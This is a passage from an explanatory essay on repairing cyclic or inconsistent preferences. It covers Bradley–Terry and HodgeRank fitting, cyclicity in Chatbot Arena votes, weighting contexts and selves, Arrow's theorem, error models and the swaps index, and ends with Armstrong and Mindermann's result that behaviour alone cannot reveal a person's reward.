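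Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the original example, A won 21 comparisons, B won 22 and C won 17. If every pair is compared equally often, the option with more wins always gets the higher score, so B comes first. The scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, roughly a tenth of the HodgeRank scores.

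These scores predict the individual comparisons poorly. The model predicts that the person will choose A over B 48% of the time, B over C 58%, and C over A 43%. The actual figures are 65%, 75% and 60%, so each prediction is about 17 percentage points too low.

A perfect cycle gives an even worse result. If the person *always* chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each flat would win equally often and all three scores would be the same. The model would then give each flat a 50% chance of being chosen in every pair, even though the person's choices were completely predictable.

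There is an argument for ignoring the cycle in this way when we know only each option's average success. Fang and colleagues note that, among models that match those averages, Bradley–Terry has the greatest total entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions about individual pairs. This makes it a natural starting point. But when we have the results for each pair, the argument is no reason to ignore the cycle they contain.

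### How often people compare each pair

When no scores fit the choices exactly, fitting the Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest, on average, to the actual ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They measure the gap for each pair by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much worse predictions are when they use the wrong probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often people compared it. Geometrically, the fit is a projection of the actual preferences onto the ones that scores can represent.

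In the flats example, suppose the person had compared A with B 40 times instead of 20 and still chosen A 65% of the time. The fit would then match that result more closely and the other two less closely. The scores would be about 0.20 for A, 0 for B and −0.20 for C. A would now come first, so asking one question more often can change the winner, as it can with the fewest-changes repair.

How often people are asked about each pair affects the final ranking only when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that if some set does fit, the model recovers the true probabilities for every pair that people compare, given enough data. Asking about one pair more often can make its estimate more precise, but it doesn't change what the model converges to.

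The way developers collect data can also guarantee that it fits the model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores always fit if the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources, such as one program that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. A developer who builds comparisons this way will find no cycles in them, even if people's preferences between the same answers are cyclic.

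Comparing every pair equally often does not guarantee that the Bradley–Terry model will recover the consistent part of the preferences, as Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. When the data are numerical strengths of preference, equal numbers of comparisons let a least-squares fit recover that part. The Bradley–Terry model uses only wins and losses and passes its scores through a curve before matching them to the data, so it can give a different result. In the example with 16, 19 and 11 choices, the person compared every pair 20 times. The model puts A first because A has 25 wins to B's 23, but the consistent part of the log odds puts B first.

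### When every majority is right but the scores are wrong

Xing's cycle test adds up the log odds around each loop to check whether any scores fit the comparisons exactly. It is much stricter than looking for a cycle of majorities. Suppose someone chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The majorities form no cycle and give the ranking A-B-C. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply along the chain, so A would have to be chosen over C about 69% of the time. No scores therefore fit these choices exactly.

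Xing offers one explanation for such failures, which is that people do not pay equal attention to every comparison. In this model, each option has a reward, meaning the value a person would give it after considering everything relevant. The log odds of choosing one option over another are then

default tendency + attention × difference in reward.

The default tendency includes habits such as picking the first answer or the longer one. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no default tendencies, the Bradley–Terry scores are the rewards multiplied by a constant. If attention varies between pairs, the scores may not be proportional to the rewards, because a large difference that is hard to notice may affect choices less than a small one that is obvious.

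Xing gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. People easily notice the difference between B and C but pay little attention when A is involved. In one version of the example, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, so the majority favours the better option in every pair.

The Bradley–Terry model nevertheless puts B first. If people compare each pair 100 times, B wins about 128 comparisons (40 against A and 88 against C), while A wins about 120. More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake. The fewest-changes repair would return A-B-C, since that ranking agrees with every majority. This example is a serious objection to fitting scores, though we can't infer from it how often attention varies this much in practice.

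No method can recover the true rewards from the choices alone. Xing proves that any rewards are compatible with any pattern of choices, given suitable default tendencies. To show this, Xing picks any rewards and any levels of attention, works out the log odds they imply, and attributes the rest of the observed log odds to the default tendencies.

For instance, we can assume flat C is really the best, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and that attention is 1 for every pair. The observed log odds for A over B are 0.62, but the rewards imply −1, so we assume a default tendency of 1.62 towards A. Doing the same for the other two pairs reproduces the person's choices exactly. We could start with different rewards and fit the choices equally well.

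In Xing's model, attention can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. Without default tendencies, the rewards must therefore match every majority preference. No rewards can do that for the flats, because the majorities form a cycle. Unequal attention could make the scores fit badly, but it could not have produced this cycle on its own.

Evidence other than the choices themselves, such as response times, may help. Xing analyzed an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, over nearly 32,000 trials. Their choices carried almost no information about how large the difference was, but their response times carried some. A slow, evenly split choice could suggest that the options are close, though Xing notes that the task tested perception, and preferences might behave differently.

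### How large the cycles are in Chatbot Arena

To see whether scores fit real comparisons of AI systems, Xing examined 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing fitted scores to the log odds and measured the circulating part with a version of Jiang and colleagues' ratio that weights each pair by its number of votes. The circulating part made up 4.2% of the total.

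Some circulation would appear by chance even if scores fitted perfectly. Xing simulated this 2,000 times and got an average of 2.5%, with 95% of the simulations below 3.5%. The excess is therefore probably real, but it is small. For comparison, the flats have a cyclicity ratio of about 86%, measured by log odds.

Using the best scores instead of the actual frequencies lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for chance, compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin toss. The result depends somewhat on how Xing treated ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened the evidence, which was then no longer statistically significant when the analysis included pairs with few votes.

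Because the votes pool many people and many prompts, we can't use them to measure how cyclic one person's preferences are. A small overall share could also hide a cycle among the best few models, as the damp flat hid the one among A, B and C.

### The case for fitting scores

One argument for score fitting is that it uses the strength of every preference. Jiang and colleagues point out that a method that looks only at the order of star ratings treats five stars against one the same as three against two. The Kemeny ranking partly solves this by counting every contradicted choice. But in a cycle of three, its result depends only on which margin is smallest. If the person had chosen B over C all 20 times instead of 15, the Kemeny ranking of the flats would be the same, while B's lead in the HodgeRank scores would grow.

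This argument is weaker when strength is inferred from how often someone makes a choice. A person might always choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical flats, even if the difference in rent is trivial. Xing's work shows the opposite problem, where people split evenly between options because they failed to notice a large difference.

Speed is a clearer advantage of HodgeRank. The number of steps it needs grows with the cube of the number of options, so 1,000 options take on the order of a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Finding the exact fewest-changes ranking for that many options may be impossible in practice. But HodgeRank more often changes preferences that were already coherent. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* found that, in a sample with ten options, HodgeRank preserved the order of only 70% of the largest coherent sets on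 average.

Scores also predict choices well when cycles are small. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that adds a separate cyclic part to the usual scores, much like the two parts of HodgeRank. Their model did better than the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge answers, but the gains were modest, such as 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. If cycles had a large effect on these judgements, we would expect a larger gain from a model that can represent them.

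Keeping the cyclic part improves the predictions but doesn't determine which option is best. Huang and colleagues therefore train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, which here means a random mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. For the flats, this mixture gives A a probability of 50%, C 30% and B 20%. Flat B would therefore be the least likely to be chosen, although both score-fitting repairs rank it first.

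## Reweighting the contexts in which choices were made

The repairs described so far work from the totals for each pair of flats. If the record also shows what the person was thinking of in each round, a repair can explain all 60 choices. It treats the person as coherent within each context, takes their ranking of the flats there, and combines the rankings by giving each context a weight. The cycle then needs no correction, but the weights for money, noise and travel are still undecided.

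### How the weights pick a flat

One simple way to combine the orders is to give each flat 2 points for coming first in a context, 1 for second and 0 for last, and to multiply the points by the context's weight. With weights of 8 for money, 7 for noise and 5 for travel, flat B scores 8 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 22. Other weights put other flats first:

| Money : noise : travel | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
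| 8 : 7 : 5 | 21 | 22 | 17 | B |
| 10 : 5 : 5 | 25 | 20 | 15 | A |
| 5 : 5 : 10 | 20 | 15 | 25 | C |

The top row weights each context by its number of rounds. Each flat's score is then the number of comparisons it won, so the ranking matches that of the score-fitting repairs.

A scores more than B when noise has less than a third of the total weight. B scores more than C when travel has less than a third, and C scores more than A when money has less than a third. Each flat therefore comes first for a third of all possible weightings. With weights of 8:7:5, noise has 35% of the total, just over a third, so B's lead is slim.

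The result depends on the points as well as the weights. If second place earned half a point instead of one, A would beat B by 18.5 to 18 with the original weights.

### What could fix the weights

How often each context occurs is the easiest thing to record, but it may be a poor guide to how often each concern will matter later. Someone choosing a flat may think mostly of money while comparing advertisements, and mostly of noise once they live there and want to sleep. Their past choices show only how often each concern came up during the search.

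Renting a flat can also change how often each context occurs. Suppose that living in A, the noisiest flat, would shift the weights to 5:10:5, and that paying the higher rent for B would shift them to 10:5:5. A person who rented either A or B would then wish they had taken the other, because they would rank B first while living in A (by 25 points to 15) and A first while living in B (by 25 to 20).

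Pettigrew (2018) discusses a similar case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think the novel poor and regret the effort. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and regret not writing it. Counting how often she holds each set of standards cannot settle whether she should write the novel, because her decision determines the count.

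Another idea is to give more weight to choices made in contexts where the person is calm or well informed. Someone who has just spent a week beside a busy road knows more about noise than someone who never has. This approach can justify discounting choices made in a panic. Giving a context zero weight amounts to declaring it mistaken. Reweighting helps less if the person is equally calm and informed in every context, as the flat-hunter may be. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* also criticizes relying on the preferences people would have with better information, because that approach cannot deal with questions of personal autonomy, and describes the idea of multiple selves as more promising.

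The person could say what the weights should be. This respects their autonomy, but their answer may depend on the context too. Suppose they always give half the weight to whatever is on their mind and a quarter to each of the other two concerns. If we ask while they are thinking of money, the weights are 10:5:5 and A wins. If we ask while they are thinking of travel, the weights are 5:5:10 and C wins. Averaging the answers by how often each context occurs would make the weights depend on frequency again.

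A higher-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences or about how to settle conflicts among them, might be more stable. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. That wish is direct evidence about the weights Giang wants, but it gives only a direction. Different weights could fit "a little more" and lead to different choices.

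### One bet chosen, the other priced higher

In the best-known preference reversal, the two contexts are two ways of asking the same question. Suppose a safe bet gives a 90% chance of £10 and a long shot gives a 10% chance of £85. Someone takes the safe bet when asked to choose between them, but when asked for their lowest selling prices, they say £8 for the safe bet and £10 for the long shot.

A common explanation is that the form of the question affects what people focus on. When people price a bet, they start from the size of the prize, because it is also an amount of money, and adjust too little for the chance of winning it. When they choose between bets, the chance of winning counts for more. Choosing therefore yields a coherent utility function that ranks the safe bet higher, while pricing yields another that ranks the long shot higher.

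With two options and rank points, no compromise is possible, so whichever context has more than half the weight decides. Weighting the contexts by how often they occur doesn't help, because that depends on how many questions of each kind the experimenter asks. Weighting them by how calm the person was doesn't help either if the person answers both questions in the same sitting. The flat-hunter could at least say that money, noise and travel all matter to them, but few people care whether they are asked for a choice or a price.

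We could try to compare how strongly the person prefers each bet. The prices favour the long shot by £2. We could measure the opposite preference using choices alone by lowering the prize of the safe bet until the person switches to the long shot. If they switch at £7, the safe bet's advantage is a 90% chance of £3. But to find out whether the person values that more than a certain £2, we would have to ask them to choose between the two or to price the chance, and their answers might again conflict.

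### Putting contexts on a common scale

Rank points treat every step in a ranking as equally large, while utilities can show that one step matters more than another. Pettigrew describes the standard way to measure utilities, which starts by assigning numbers such as 0 and 1 to the worst and best options. On the 0-to-1 scale, an option has a utility of 0.05 if the person is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 5% chance of the best option and a 95% chance of the worst.

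This works within one context but doesn't make the numbers comparable between contexts. Suppose someone has different utilities for four holidays when they are tired and when they are restless, and gives the two contexts equal weight:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility when tired | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility when restless | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 |
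| Total with equal variances | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2 | 0 |

One rule makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size in every context. The utilities already satisfy it, so we add them unchanged, and B wins. Another rule divides the utilities in each context by their standard deviation, so that every context has the same variance. The standard deviation is about 0.43 in the tired context and 0.5 in the restless one, so the tired utilities grow more and A wins.

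If a unit of utility when tired is worth *s* units when restless, A scores *s* and B scores 0.05*s* + 1, so A wins if *s* is more than about 1.05. Scaling the two contexts to have equal ranges makes *s* equal to 1, and B wins. Scaling them to have equal variances makes *s* about 1.17, and A wins. Multiplying a context's utilities by *s* has the same effect as multiplying its weight by *s*, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

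Both rules also let unattractive options influence the result. Suppose the person learns of a holiday E, which has a utility of −1 when they are restless and 0 when they are tired. To keep the ranges equal, we have to halve all the gaps in the restless context. A then beats B by 1.5 to 1.05, although nothing about A or B has changed. Pettigrew makes the same objection with a man who imagines worse and worse torments. Under the equal-range rule, each new torment increases the utility of a lemon ice cream.

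Equalizing the variances works no better. If D, which never ranks above joint last, becomes unavailable, the totals are about 2.17 for A and 2.23 for B, so B wins.

Asking the person to compare the contexts seems more promising than either rule. One method is to measure their preferences against something they value equally in both contexts. Suppose that, when tired, the person cares as much about getting A instead of D as about getting six cinema tickets. When restless, they care as much about getting B instead of A as about getting five. If a ticket is worth the same to them in either mood, *s* is 1.2, and A wins by 1.2 to 1.06.

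Pettigrew shows that fixing the unit of each context's utility scale is enough only if the options don't affect which contexts arise. Adding 10 to every utility in one context makes no difference as long as that context occurs equally often whatever the person chooses. But if choosing flat A would make them think of noise more often, adding 10 to every utility in the noise context would favour A. We would then have to fix the zero of each scale too.

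Pettigrew's own solution fixes both by comparing changes between contexts with differences within one. For example, the person might judge that the value a quiet flat gains when they turn from thinking about money to thinking about noise equals the difference in value between two particular flats when they are thinking about money. Two suitable judgements like this put both contexts on the same scale. Making them seems reasonable for moods that someone experiences every week, but much harder for a future self they have never been, such as a parent. Even with familiar moods, the person has to be in some context when they make the judgement, and that context may influence their answer.

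Once the utilities are comparable, Pettigrew argues for combining them by a weighted average. If each context's utilities are treated as a point in space, the possible weighted averages for three contexts fill the triangle between their points. For any compromise outside the triangle, some point in the triangle is closer to all three corners, so the compromise departs from every context more than it needs to. The argument depends on measuring closeness by ordinary straight-line distance, which Pettigrew defends separately. It leaves the weights open, because it doesn't rule out any point in the triangle.

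### Voting among selves

Combining contexts is like holding an election in which each context is a voter. May used this idea in 1954 to explain circular preferences. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (2007), Green and Hojman developed it into a way to judge whether a change makes an inconsistent person better off. They explain the person's choices as a compromise among several conflicting preferences held at once, and infer those preferences from the choices.

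Usually, more than one set of preferences fits the choices. Suppose someone choosing between pairs of three flats, A, B and C, picks each flat in a pair half the time. Two selves with the orders A-B-C and C-B-A would explain this, but so would two with the orders B-A-C and C-A-B. Under the first explanation, B can at best tie for first place, however the selves are weighted, while under the second, B wins as soon as the B-A-C self gets more than half the weight. Green and Hojman find all the sets that fit and use them to calculate upper and lower bounds on how much better or worse off a change makes the person. Apesteguia and Ballester note that the resulting ranking is the same as one the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed independently.

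Elections have a well-known difficulty of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces it with three voters whose orders are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, exactly the orders of the flat-hunter's contexts. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet five conditions. Applied to one person, they are:

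- The method works for any combination of coherent orders.
- It always returns a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every context puts X above Y, so does the result.
- No single context always gets its way.
- Whether X ranks above Y depends only on how each context orders X and Y.

Following the majority on each pair breaks the second condition, as the flats show. Always following the money context breaks the fourth, and using rank points breaks the last. Suppose a bar opens under flat C, so that the order for noise changes from B-C-A to B-A-C. With weights of 8:7:5, A now has 28 points and overtakes B, which still has 22, even though neither flat's noise level has changed and every context orders A and B as before.

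Pettigrew does not find the last condition very plausible for a person's selves. If someone ranks several options between X and Y, that is some evidence that they strongly prefer one to the other, and rank points can reflect this. But as the bar shows, it can be poor evidence. Pettigrew concludes that we should use the strengths of preferences directly whenever we know them.

*Plural identities and preference formation* applies Arrow's approach to a person whose identities rank only some of the options. Under slightly modified conditions, one identity determines the person's overall preferences, and the gaps in its ranking carry over. If that identity were being a parent, and it didn't rank two jobs, the person would have no overall preference between them, even if their other identities ranked them.

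### How contexts differ from voters

In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) describes the common assumption that rational choice theory is less problematic for one person than for a group. The assumption is right in some respects. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, but the flat-hunter experiences all three contexts and may be able to compare how much each flat matters in them.

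Even a rough comparison can avoid the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article shows that the conditions are compatible if voters *grade* the options and the result follows the median grade. This requires a grade such as "good" to mean the same thing in every context. Using the median can also produce ties. If a flat is graded good when it ranks first, acceptable when second and poor when third, all three flats have a median grade of acceptable over the 20 rounds.

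One person's contexts may also be more alike than the voters in an election. Suppose the contexts differ only in how warm the person likes a room, and in each one the person likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of equally weighted contexts, the majorities then cannot form a cycle, and the median favourite temperature wins. The flats don't fit this pattern, because the middle one of three options would never come last in any context, and each flat comes last in one.

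Tactical voting is also less of a worry, since moods, unlike voters, cannot misreport their rankings to get a better result. Pettigrew considers someone who deliberately learns to dislike an option so that another ranks higher overall, but doubts that people can easily do this.

The fourth condition has less force for moods than for citizens, who have a right to a say in how they are governed. Nobody is wronged if a person always follows the preference order they have when calm. Pettigrew still thinks that no self should always decide. In one of his examples, Aneri can work in conservation, which suits her present values, or join the police, which would gradually change her values until they suited police work. Letting either self dictate would prevent her from weighing both sets of values. His view seems right for a future self who has to live with the decision, but less so for a passing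 mood.

Contexts are more troublesome than voters in one important respect, because their number isn't fixed. Suppose we give money, noise and travel equal weight, so that all three flats tie. If we then split travel into commuting and visiting friends, and the order is C-A-B for both, giving the four contexts equal weight has the same effect as weighting the original three 5:5:10. This is like giving one voter in an election two ballots, and it makes C win.

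The freedom to add contexts also makes it hard to test whether someone has several selves. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that multi-self theories typically have no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves, even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine. A repair that explains every choice by adding selves may therefore reveal very little about the person.

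### Hidden context in preference learning

Developers who train AI systems on human choices often don't know the context of each choice. In 2023, *Distributional Preference Learning* proposed a way to detect these hidden contexts. The method estimates a range of possible scores for each option and how likely each score is, rather than a single score. A wide spread can be a sign that something missing from the data affects people's preferences.

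A developer can also use the spread to be cautious. With rank points, flat A scores 2 in 40% of rounds but 0 in 35%, while B scores 2 in 35% and 0 in 25%. A developer who wants to avoid bad outcomes would pick B, and one who wants the best chance of the top option would pick A. The method helps developers see this choice, but they still have to decide how cautious to be. Its inventors also left open the conditions under which it estimates the spread accurately.

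*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes later methods that sort the people giving feedback into hidden types, learn a variable for each user, or fit a mixture of several reward functions. These methods are mainly meant to find differences between people. A system that learned one fixed set of scores for each user would still average the flat-hunter's contexts together.

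Chawla and colleagues looked for several orders within a single language model. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, varying the wording and which option came first. In nearly every case, the inconsistencies were too large for a single set of scores with random noise to explain. They then fitted mixtures of up to five sets of scores and tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, the mixtures predicted the models' choices at least as well as a single set did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Gemma 4 31B, among other exceptions, needed only one order for every task except jokes. The researchers had no independent evidence that the orders correspond to anything inside the models.

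Some of the orders seem to reflect different values. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, which came from many people, the largest component favored protecting children and pregnant women, and the second largest favored protecting doctors and executives. Other orders seem to reflect confusion. For example, the model DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two components and 41st in the largest. Reweighting these components would be the wrong way to fix this, because a city's population is a fact that can be looked up.

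## Treating some choices as mistakes

When a language model gives Denver two different ranks by population, at least one must be wrong. Some repairs of inconsistent preferences rest on a similar assumption, that a person has one true ranking and any inconsistency comes from mistakes in following it. On this view, the right repair is the one that recovers the true ranking.

That would give us a reason to prefer one repair to another. But to know which repair recovers the true ranking, we need an error model, which describes how often and in what circumstances people choose the option they like less.

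### How the error model picks the repair

The Marquis de Condorcet proposed the simplest error model in the 18th century. Every choice is right with the same probability, which is above 50%, and no choice affects another. If that probability is *p*, a ranking that contradicts *k* of the flat-hunter's 60 choices gives the whole record a probability of

p^(60 − k) × (1 − p)^k

Each extra contradiction replaces a factor of *p* with the smaller factor 1 − *p*, so the most likely ranking is always the one that contradicts the fewest choices. For the flats, that is A-B-C, which contradicts 24 choices, while B-C-A contradicts 26. If each choice is right 60% of the time, the record is 2.25 times as probable under A-B-C as under B-C-A.

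The likeliest *ranking* need not start with the option that is likeliest to be *best*. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that Condorcet's method correctly identifies the likeliest ranking, but that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. We can check this for the flats. Suppose all six rankings were equally likely before the person made any choices. The probability that A is best is then the combined probability of A-B-C and A-C-B, and the same method works for B and C:

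| How often each choice is right | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 34.9% | 35.7% | 29.4% |
| 60% | 61.8% | 32.4% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 83.6% | 15.9% | 0.5% |

Flat B is most likely to be the best if the person's accuracy is below about 52.5%, and flat A is most likely to be the best if it is higher. When choices are nearly random, both rankings that put a given flat first count almost equally, so B comes out ahead because its rankings contradict fewer choices on average. The two rankings with B first contradict 26 and 30 choices, an average of 28, while the two with A first contradict 24 and 34, an average of 29.

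*Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* describes Young's general finding that the option with the highest Borda count is most likely to be best when accuracy is near 50%. When accuracy is near 100%, the option most likely to be best is the one whose worst result against any rival is least bad. Here that option is A, whose worst result is 8 wins out of 20, compared with 7 for B and 5 for C.

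If A-B-C is the true ranking, the person chose correctly 36 times out of 60 (60%). A is therefore the better guess under this model, although 60 choices are too few to measure the person's accuracy precisely.

The model is hard to believe, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. Suppose people choose correctly 55% of the time between neighbours in the true ranking, and 65% of the time between the first and last flats. The most likely ranking is now B-A-C, which makes the record more than five times as probable as A-B-C does. This ranking puts the pair with the most one-sided result, B and C, furthest apart. As *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* points out, the most likely ranking under models of this kind can change with the exact probabilities someone assumes. The Bradley–Terry model, in which accuracy also depends on how far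 apart two options are, ranks B first as well.

Condorcet's assumption that no choice affects another also fits the flats badly. If A-B-C were the true ranking and each choice had a 60% chance of being right, each round would have a 24% chance of containing a cycle, so we would expect about five cycles in 20 rounds. There are none, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. The person followed a coherent order in every round, and all 24 "mistakes" come from rounds in which they were thinking of noise or travel. Someone who had only the totals could not run this test, and might accept the error model.

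Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, started with voting rules and asked which ones have an error model that justifies them. They treated each ballot as an imperfect reading of a correct outcome, independent of the other ballots. In the flats example, each round corresponds to a ballot.

The Borda count passes this test. In one model that justifies it, a ballot is twice as likely for each extra point it gives to the best option. With three flats, the best one then comes first in four sevenths of rounds, second in two sevenths and last in one seventh. B has 22 points to A's 21, so B is twice as likely as A to be the best flat.

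Other voting rules cannot be justified as ways to estimate the correct winner. If one option is the most likely winner on Monday's ballots and also on Tuesday's, it must be the most likely winner on all of them together, because we combine independent evidence by multiplying probabilities. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, can violate this requirement. Suppose that on Monday four ballots say A-B-C, six say B-A-C and three say C-A-B. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 7 to 6. On Tuesday, B and C swap places on every ballot, and A wins again. Over both days, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first. No model with independent ballots can therefore make the single transferable vote the best way to estimate the winner. Conitzer and Sandholm prove the same for ranked pairs, a rule that accepts the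 largest majorities first, much like the shortcut that Maas and colleagues tested. They also prove that no such model justifies the full ranking that ranked pairs produces.

If ballots can depend on one another, we can find an error model that justifies any rule. We only need to assume that the records on which the rule would give the wrong answer never occur. So a company can't justify its preferred repair just by producing an error model that supports it. It also has to show that people make errors in that way.

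### When the swaps index finds the true ranking

A repair that works under many error models is safer than one that depends on a single model. Apesteguia and Ballester prove a result of this kind for the swaps index, which counts the available options that a ranking puts above the chosen one in each choice, then adds up those counts.

Their condition is that, for every pair of options, the person must choose the better one at least as often as the worse one across all the menus that contain both, and strictly more often if any of those menus contains only those two. When this holds, the true ranking minimizes the number of swaps. If the person also faces every possible menu, it is the only ranking that does.

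The proof starts from any wrong ranking, which must place some worse option directly above a better one. Exchanging these two options changes the number of swaps only for menus that contain both. It adds one swap each time the person chose the worse option from those menus and removes one each time they chose the better option. Since the person chose the better option at least as often, the total cannot rise. Repeating this step eventually produces the true ranking, which therefore needs no more swaps than the starting ranking.

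Several common models of error satisfy the condition. In one group, which includes the Bradley–Terry model, a random error changes how attractive each option seems at the moment of choice. In another, the person usually picks the best option but sometimes picks another at random. In a third, choosing carefully takes effort, and the person accepts some risk of error to save effort.

The theorem also distinguishes the swaps index from the Houtman–Maks method, which picks the ranking that requires discarding the fewest observations. Suppose the true order is x, y, z. When only y and z are available, the person chooses z slightly more often, but from the full menu they choose y much more often than z. The condition can still hold, because it combines choices across menus. If x stays on top, Houtman–Maks discards every choice of y or z from the full menu, whichever way it ranks the two. Its ranking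 of y and z then depends only on choices from the menu containing just those two, so it wrongly puts z above y.

If the person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the swaps index and the Bradley–Terry scores would produce the same ranking, given enough data. They rank flats A and B differently, so either the record is too small or the model is wrong.

The condition cannot hold for the flats if the recorded frequencies are accurate. Each menu has only two flats, so the condition requires the better one to be chosen more often on every menu. No ranking of the flats can meet that requirement when the majorities form a cycle. The theorem can apply only if at least one majority arose by chance. This is possible for the one for C over A, which is the narrowest of the three.

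### Biases that the theorem does not cover

The condition allows for mistakes as long as they don't systematically favour worse options. Suppose a person's true order is A-B-C, but 60% of the time they take whichever flat an app lists first. If the app always lists C first, they choose C over A, and C over B, 60% of the time. If it alternates which of A and B it lists first, they choose A over B 70% of the time. The swaps index then returns C-A-B, which puts the worst flat on top. These majorities contain no cycle, so they give no sign that anything needs repair.

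If the app listed each flat first equally often, the person would choose the better flat in each pair 70% of the time, and the swaps index would recover A-B-C. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, prove a similar result for shoppers who can divide their money between goods in infinitely many ways. Framing does not prevent the index from recovering their preferences if the framing affects only the scattered errors and averages out across the different presentations of each budget.

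They also show that the method can fail when a person usually accepts the default option, even though it isn't the best one. It can also fail when a person finds it hard to learn what the options are like. That person tends to choose what has usually been good in the past, and so may choose the worse of two options more often than the better one.

Even errors that favour neither direction can bias an estimate of someone's preferences. In another of Lu and Netzer's examples, a customer chooses how much insurance to buy, and their dislike of risk varies evenly around its true level. Each further increase in that dislike adds less cover than the last, so their purchases cluster near the highest level of cover. The swaps index treats the most common choices as the best ones, and so overestimates how much the customer dislikes risk.

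Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge a related problem with options that people fail to notice. Suppose A is better than B, but a person notices A only 40% of the time and, independently, notices B 90% of the time. They choose A whenever they notice it, which is 40% of the time, and choose B when they notice only B, which is 54% of the time. A generalized version of the index can correct for this by treating the options differently. But someone has to decide how to treat each option, and no one can tell from the choices alone whether a person overlooked A or disliked it.

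### Why behaviour cannot show which choices are mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They model a person as two functions. The *reward* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to take it. The *planner* turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both functions from it.

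Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always does what the person does. Xing's result about attention and default tendencies has the same form.

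An AI that guesses the reward can therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure harm by regret, which is how far the AI's result falls short of the best it could have achieved, according to the true reward. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the AI does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

Suppose that, under some reward, the best plan is worth 1 and the worst is worth −1, and that no reward allows a larger gap. The largest possible regret is then 2. If the AI's plan is worth *v*, its regret is 1 − *v*. But the person's behaviour is also compatible with the opposite reward. If that is the true reward, the plan is worth −*v* and its regret is 1 + *v*. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one must be 1 or more.

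Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They identify three explanations that are very simple and clearly wrong:

| Reward | Planner | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every action | Does what the person does, whatever the reward | Wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Wants exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
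| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Always does what they least want |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Running any correct planner on its reward produces the person's behaviour, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines of code to that description, so each is almost as short as possible.

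A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay, and why the effect is greater for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it. They do prove that each realistic explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever reward it is given.

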